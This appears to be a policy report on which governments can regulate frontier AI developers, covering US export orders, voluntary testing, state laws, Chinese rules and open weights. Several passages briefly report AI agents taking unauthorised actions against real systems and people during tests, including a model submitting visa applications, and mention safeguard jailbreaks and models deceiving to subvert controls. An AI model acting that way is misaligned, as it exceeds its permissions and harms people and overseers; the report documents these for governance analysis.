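# Jurisdiction and frontier AI regulation: how far the United States decides, and how people elsewhere can influence the outcome

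## How a government can reach a frontier AI developer

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Most frontier developers are American, but their models run on chips made in Taiwan and have customers all over the world. Several governments can therefore have a legal claim on the same model. The strength of each claim depends on jurisdiction, which means both a government's legal authority over a person, company, thing or act and the territory where that authority applies.

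### Where the developers and their computers are

The five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. All five are American-owned. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google and Meta have theirs in Silicon Valley, and xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their closest rivals are Chinese, and the analyst Dan Wang puts the American laboratories six to nine months ahead in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also train general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both below the frontier, which it sets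 at 10²⁶ training operations, a threshold taken from a California statute.

Most compute, the capacity to train and run AI models, is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taipei on the same research, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. China's share is larger, about 18 percent, when measured by the number of chips, because China relies more on weaker ones.

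Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, so the real share is probably higher. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total compute.

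OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers from the big cloud companies, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Much of Anthropic's compute is on an Amazon campus in Indiana. xAI has two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and this year agreed to rent all of the first one to Anthropic. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than the Indiana campus alone. They could identify no major AI site operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

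A frontier AI developer's foreign links are its suppliers and customers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Customers are much more scattered. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when foreign users lost access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026, a British member of parliament said they included hospitals, companies and researchers in his country. Nolan also cites official figures showing that the European Union gets about 70 percent of its cloud computing from suppliers outside its borders.

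### Google DeepMind and the middle powers

Google DeepMind is an awkward case because its headquarters are in one country and its owner is in another. It began as a British company in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it absorbed Google's other main AI laboratory in 2023. The Wikipedia article *Google DeepMind* lists a London headquarters, about 6,000 staff, and research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland. Its owner is Alphabet, Google's American parent company.

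According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report* (2025), the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, provides research and development services to other companies in the Alphabet group. Those companies may also be the formal employers of its staff. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, gives this interpretation of DeepMind's accounts, but its page is machine-written, so it is a lead rather than firm evidence.

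Britain therefore has full legal authority over the London offices and the people who work there. It could demand documents, inspect the premises or forbid some kinds of work, but it cannot easily order Alphabet to alter a finished model that runs in an American data centre. The United States can give Alphabet such an order if it has a law to back it, and Alphabet controls the London laboratory. Because ownership matters more here than the address of the head office, Google DeepMind counts as an American developer with a very large British presence.

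That leaves the United Kingdom among the middle powers. A middle power is a state, or the EU, that hosts no frontier developer of its own but has a market, skills, supplies or diplomatic weight that developers and great powers care about. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of the term, and this one is specific to AI. Schwab and colleagues use a similar definition and apply it to a sample that includes France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. They also count the United Kingdom as a middle power, although their test is based on where a developer has its headquarters, and a strict reading would make it hard to count a country with a developer headquartered in London.

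Schwab and colleagues write that each of these places must govern models from "companies it cannot license or tax". This is slightly overstated, since a country can tax a foreign company's local business and license what it sells there. But the claim holds for the decisions that matter most, which the developer makes elsewhere.

### Five grounds for legal authority

Lawyers distinguish the authority to make a rule from the power to enforce it. A parliament can pass a law about conduct abroad, but its police and inspectors generally cannot act there. The Permanent Court of International Justice said in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that a state controls AI only where it is both willing and able to do so, and that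 private companies otherwise remain free to decide.

Governments have five main grounds for acting on a developer.

Territory is the oldest ground for jurisdiction. A state may regulate the people inside its borders, and the buildings and machines there, whoever owns them. Tennessee and the federal government can both set conditions on the data centres in Memphis, and could do so even if the owner were French. The weakness of territorial jurisdiction is that people can use computers from far away. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because cloud companies rent out so much capacity remotely.

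A state may also regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Jurisdiction based on nationality would let the United States give Alphabet orders about work done in London. The countries that have jurisdiction by nationality can be quite different from those that have it by territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries take part in each. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one of them is produced in Switzerland. Vietnam has one element linked to its own companies and four produced on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

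The third ground is the effect of a company's conduct on a market. A government can impose duties on anyone who sells to people in its territory, even if the seller has no office there. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its duties apply when a developer places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A government can enforce such a law by fining the developer or shutting it out of the market, so the EU has little leverage over a developer with no sales or assets in Europe.

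An export control requires government permission before goods, technology or access goes to foreign persons. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models applied the same kind of power to access. Smugglers evade controls on goods. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers can also generally rent time legally on chips that stay outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

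The last ground is contract or purchase. In December 2025, Google DeepMind and the British government announced a partnership on science and clean energy (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). A government that buys AI services can also ask for test results or security measures as a condition of the sale. This approach requires no legal authority over the developer, which makes it attractive to a middle power. But the developer has to agree, and the contract does not bind its rivals.

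### The stages of a model's life

Which of these grounds a government can use changes as a model moves from the chip factory to the customer.

| Stage | Governments that can act directly | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | United States, Taiwan, countries that supply tools and materials | Export control, territory |
| Training | The developer's home country and the country of the data centre (usually the United States for both) | Nationality, territory |
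| Internal deployment | The same as for training; others mainly by agreement | Nationality, territory, contract |
| Release | The home country, and every country or bloc where the model goes on sale | Nationality, export control, market effects |
| Use | The country where the user is; the home country while the developer still controls access | Territory, purchase, export control |

Chips are the first stage at which a government can reach a developer, and power over them is divided between the United States and Taiwan. American companies design most of the leading chips, but Taiwan has the factories, and 何 reports that nearly all advanced AI chips are also packaged there, meaning assembled into working units. Either government could interrupt the supply, but neither could use that power to write a detailed safety rule for one model, because the same chip can train a dangerous model or a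 harmless one.

During training, the developer feeds data through thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Training determines most of what the model can do, and every product later built on the model inherits those abilities. A government that wants to prevent a capability, rather than punish its misuse, therefore has to influence training. For the five largest developers, that mostly means influencing an American company's decision about computers located in the United States.

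The next stage is internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it or without releasing it at all. Laws about sales have the least force here because no foreign customer has the model yet. A model can still do harm at this stage. In July 2026, two frontier developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published accounts of AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A foreign government can learn about a model this early if the developer gives the government's testers access, but it usually cannot require the developer to do so.

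A foreign government with a large market gains the most influence over a developer at release, when it can set conditions of sale. The developer can meet those conditions, change the model for that market alone, or not release it there. The developer's home country can also forbid release, either entirely or only abroad. Release is the last point at which anyone can hold back an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run.

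Once the model is in use, almost every government has some authority, because the hospitals, banks or schools using it are on that government's territory. Middle powers have concentrated their rules on this stage. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions concern what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The count excludes defence and national security, where much of the law is secret.

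### Four meanings of "decisive"

People who call the United States decisive for AI regulation may mean any of four separate things, and a government can score high on one and low on another.

1. Can this government alone stop or change a model for everyone? A yes requires an order that the developer must obey and that alters or withdraws the model for users in every country. A ban on sales in one market would not count.

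2. Can others change the model without its consent? Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to satisfy a European rule and then, to avoid keeping two versions, ships it worldwide. Or suppose it adopts a testing method from a laboratory in Montreal. The model has changed and Washington has had no say.

3. Can it block others' rules or access? This is the power of a veto. A government could cut off foreign users, or threaten tariffs until another government drops a law, without having any rules of its own for how developers build models.

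4. Would its rules suffice without theirs? Even a strict American law, fully enforced, might leave out Chinese developers, models that are already public, and companies that move abroad. If the gap is large, the United States could be the most powerful regulator in the world and still need the others.

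## What the United States can require of its own developers

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety rules for frontier models. When officials wanted to restrict two such models in June 2026, they used an export law, and both were offline within five hours. For almost everything else, the federal government relies on promises from developers. State legislatures, chiefly those of California and New York, set the binding rules on how developers must manage the risks of their models.

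| Instrument | Force | Demand on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Binding | Obtain a licence before controlled goods or technology go to foreign persons |
| Agreements with CAISI, a federal testing body | Voluntary | Give government testers access before release |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for developers | Give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities |
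| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Set up internal controls, outside audits and oversight by the board |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Binding | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Binding | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |

Congress could go much further. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce among the states and with other countries, which covers any company that sells a model over the internet. Congress could require a licence to train or release a frontier model, although developers might argue in court that this restrained speech. The president has less power, because an executive order directs federal agencies and binds a private company only where another source, usually a statute, already gives the government that authority.

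The government can also put pressure on developers as a customer. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The Pentagon had wanted terms that allowed any lawful use, and Anthropic had asked for exceptions covering autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also prohibited defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. Anthropic went to court rather than accept the terms. Losing a very large customer hurt the company but did not give the government control over its models.

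### Voluntary testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Under all these agreements, CAISI staff assess a model's capabilities and their implications for national security before the model's public release. CAISI cannot forbid a release, and a developer can decline to sign an agreement. The US government has also asked that British testers not be given access to models.

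The administration briefly considered something stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access to Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems autonomously. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, as saying that future models with such security implications might reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". That would have come close to licensing, but the drafters dropped it. The White House seemed ready to sign an order in late May and then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access before a developer shared a model with other partners, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The version that Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30, according to *Artificial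 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary procedure for developers. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. This is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental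 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The procedure's threshold depends on cyber capability alone, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Outsiders also cannot see the terms. On 9 September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework that officials had drawn up under the order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the government was obtaining priority access to frontier models through a confidential process.

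### The export order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, a week after the executive order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They had the same underlying capabilities, but Mythos was for selected users, while Fable went on general sale with extra safeguards against misuse such as hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had already done much of what the voluntary system was meant to encourage.

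On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the company would need a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Press reports traced the requirement to another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and access its full hacking abilities.

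Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at such short notice, so it blocked everyone from using Fable. Its other models stayed available. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was sending Fable a test message every minute that evening, lost access at 9:59 pm Eastern time, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The company had good reason to hurry, because wilful violations of the export act can bring up to twenty years in prison.

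Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine who is right. Some observers thought the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was.

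The government eased the licence requirement in stages, starting with organisations in the United States. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. More than 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States, could use the model again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The letter did not mention Fable. The same day, Mayer Brown notes, another developer said it would at first offer its new models only to a small group of partners. The government had requested this limit, and the developer had given it the partners' names.

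The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

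The June case is the clearest evidence that one government can stop a frontier model for everyone. It also shows how the US government can pressure developers to take part in a voluntary system. The executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory preclearance. But by the end of the month, every developer knew that the Commerce Department, which asks for early access through CAISI, could also take a product off the market on a Friday evening. That gives developers a strong reason to grant early access. However, the government acted on two models from one company and published no standard that the others could follow.

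### The legal grounds for the order

Export lawyers call this kind of document an "is-informed" letter, because it privately informs a company that it needs a licence for some activity. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by the law and policy site Just Security, explains that these letters usually concern particular customers and that a public rule often follows. It describes the letter to Anthropic as unprecedented in its breadth.

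The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act lets it place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Mayer Brown found the use of both provisions novel because of what the government controlled, what it treated as an export, and whom it shut out.

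Export law covers "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Plans for a missile qualify because the missile is on the control list. The June letter named no item that Fable or Mythos was needed to develop, produce or use. A January 2025 rule had applied to model weights, or trained parameters, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. If the June letter controlled the models themselves, it was the first export control to do so.

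The customers also never received the weights. They sent text to Anthropic's computers and got text back. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power today.

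The government's case was weakest on whom it could shut out. Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence services in specific countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about those services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

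One customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the directive, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Such cases are hard to win because the export act exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. The withdrawal of the controls also removed much of what Legion wanted cancelled, and no court appears to have ruled on the government's theory. The Commerce Department can therefore try the same thing again, and the next developer will have a few hours to decide whether to obey or risk a court challenge.

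Even if the theory is sound, export control is a poor way to make safety rules. It lets officials decide who may receive a model, but they can require a developer to run a particular test or change its training only as a condition the developer accepts in return for a licence. It also has little force while a model is used only inside the company by American staff. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which the department would publish technical criteria for the models that worry it, so that all developers would know which models were covered.

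### The White House Accord

The administration responded to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta's disclosures of the summer's incidents with AI agents during testing with a pledge instead of a law. On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all AI.

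*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the models from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. On paper, the Accord covers more than the June executive order, because it includes biological risk and applies from training onwards.

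The pact creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the pact was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

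A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now follows up the pledges. Trump announced it on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Within days, it took its first action, telling developers to report incidents like one involving an Anthropic model, which a State Department spokesman had said submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the action. The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

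The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable that the task force had agreed with the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not started work.

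The pledges may gain some legal weight indirectly. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Officials singled out controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors might therefore treat a company under investigation for some other offence more leniently if it had kept its pledges. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that advertised safety controls it did not have. Both possibilities depend on officials choosing to bring a case.

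### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California had a binding law on frontier developers nine months before the Accord. Its first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a much lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

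SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need over 3,000 years to do 10²⁶, so only companies with enormous data centres qualify. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which the act defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

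A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played. It must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

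Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests and hurt nobody, so developers may not have been required to report them.

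The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026. But a developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own published framework. The act therefore makes the safety measures each company chooses enforceable, which the Accord does not do. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

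New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the state is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act has no protections for whistleblowers. CSIS reports that an early version required outside evaluation of models, but after fierce opposition the final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. California's legislators had added and then removed a similar requirement. Illinois has since approved a bill, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation, so the audits that developers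 agreed to voluntarily at the White House's request may become a legal duty in one state.

State law can reach developers beyond a state's borders. Most of the largest developers are based in California, and the RAISE Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. Few developers would stop operating in either state. Because the frameworks are public, regulators and researchers in other countries can read them and hold companies to them, which nobody can do with the secret federal framework.

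CSIS compared the state bills with the EU's rules and found that both require developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. It also found that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state's. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act, as signed, gives a state official the power to approve a model before release or defines how much risk is too much. The federal government can stop a model but has no public standard for deciding when to do so, though California, which lacks that power, has something closer to a standard.

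### Federal pre-emption and the bills in Congress

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a state law that conflicts with it. An executive order cannot pre-empt state law without support from a statute. The Trump administration has wanted to pre-empt state AI laws from early on, but Congress has so far refused. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

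Trump then tried other ways to discourage state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge these laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". A lawsuit can succeed only if a judge finds that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The funding threat works only on states that need the money and expect to lose it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws. The administration has no such legal tools against the EU's rules and has used trade pressure instead.

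In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would give the administration part of what it wants. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably be suspended, because both are about the development of models, though the federal duties would partly overlap with theirs. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the plan did too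 little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators had a stronger draft by September. It would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and would let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft too would override state AI laws. Anthropic had asked for such a power to block models in its 12 June statement, provided the process was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". A statute like this could give what the Commerce Department did that evening a much firmer legal basis, with criteria that developers could read in advance and decisions they could contest.

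The two drafts compete with dozens of bills that members of both chambers had introduced by mid-September to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). There is no sign that Congress had passed either draft by early December, and the administration was still negotiating deadlines for voluntary pledges. A weak federal law with strong pre-emption of state law would leave American developers under fewer binding rules than they have now. Unless Congress or a court intervenes first, the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

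## What United States law does not reach: Chinese developers, open weights and relocation

If Congress passed the stronger Senate draft and officials enforced it fully, every American developer would have to satisfy the federal government before releasing a dangerous model. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek mostly would not have to, and neither would anyone who had already downloaded their models. An American company that disliked the rules might also try to move abroad. Whether the rules would be enough depends largely on how capable the models beyond their reach are.

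### The gap in capability and computing power

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and it was 93 days behind the American frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes this figure from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models of different ages on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release. The figure covers only public models, so American laboratories may be further ahead in private.

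Other measures give a longer gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the later GLM-5.3 had not narrowed the gap further.

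Open models lag further on tests that developers cannot see in advance. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's private test, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The estimates of the lag run from about three months to ten, and the longer ones are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

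The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. It estimates the site's power capacity from the number and size of its cooling units, then considers which Huawei chips could fill the buildings. It estimates that the campus has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, or about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The plausible range is 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of it is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

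Chinese developers can stay so close to the leader with so little hardware of their own partly because they also use foreign hardware. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity open to China this year at about a million H100-equivalents. That is twelve times the capacity of Horinger, or nearly that of Colossus 2. Catching up also takes fewer resources than leading, since the leader has already shown which methods work. But a country short of chips can run fewer copies of a model once it has one, which a lag measured in days does not show.

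### What Chinese law requires

American law has some power over Chinese developers through their sales to Americans and the chips they buy. The rules on safety management are less useful here. For example, CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, far below the revenue threshold for California's heaviest duties.

China has its own binding rules. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a category that includes most chatbots, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of a sample acceptably. Most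 of the risks concern content, such as incitement to subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must remove it, stop the model from producing it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who break the law, and explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Since September 2025, it has also had to label AI-generated material.

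Chinese law therefore requires a government check before a public launch, which neither US federal law nor California law does. But the check is for other dangers, and neither the 2023 measures nor the 2024 standard sets a pass mark for hacking ability, help with biological weapons or loss of control. The measures also exempt research and any service that the mainland public cannot use, so they do little about internal deployment or weights that foreigners download.

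Beijing probably has more power than the written law gives it. CERRE describes Chinese AI companies as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives, so officials may not need a statute to stop a release. In October 2026 China also proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the final rules count publishing a model's weights as an export, Beijing could use them against the most capable open releases.

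### Why nobody can recall published weights

The June order against Fable worked because every copy of the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped only Anthropic's own service.

Weights are files, so once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them, share them and run them on a private machine. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, and AISI describes this loss as permanent. A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but a user who holds the weights can often undo that training easily. Some models comply with some harmful requests even without this change. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it refused none of them.

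Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but the ban did not stop people from downloading the weights, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS points out that the EU's AI Act already formally applies to foreign developers, but is hard to enforce against a file that people can copy.

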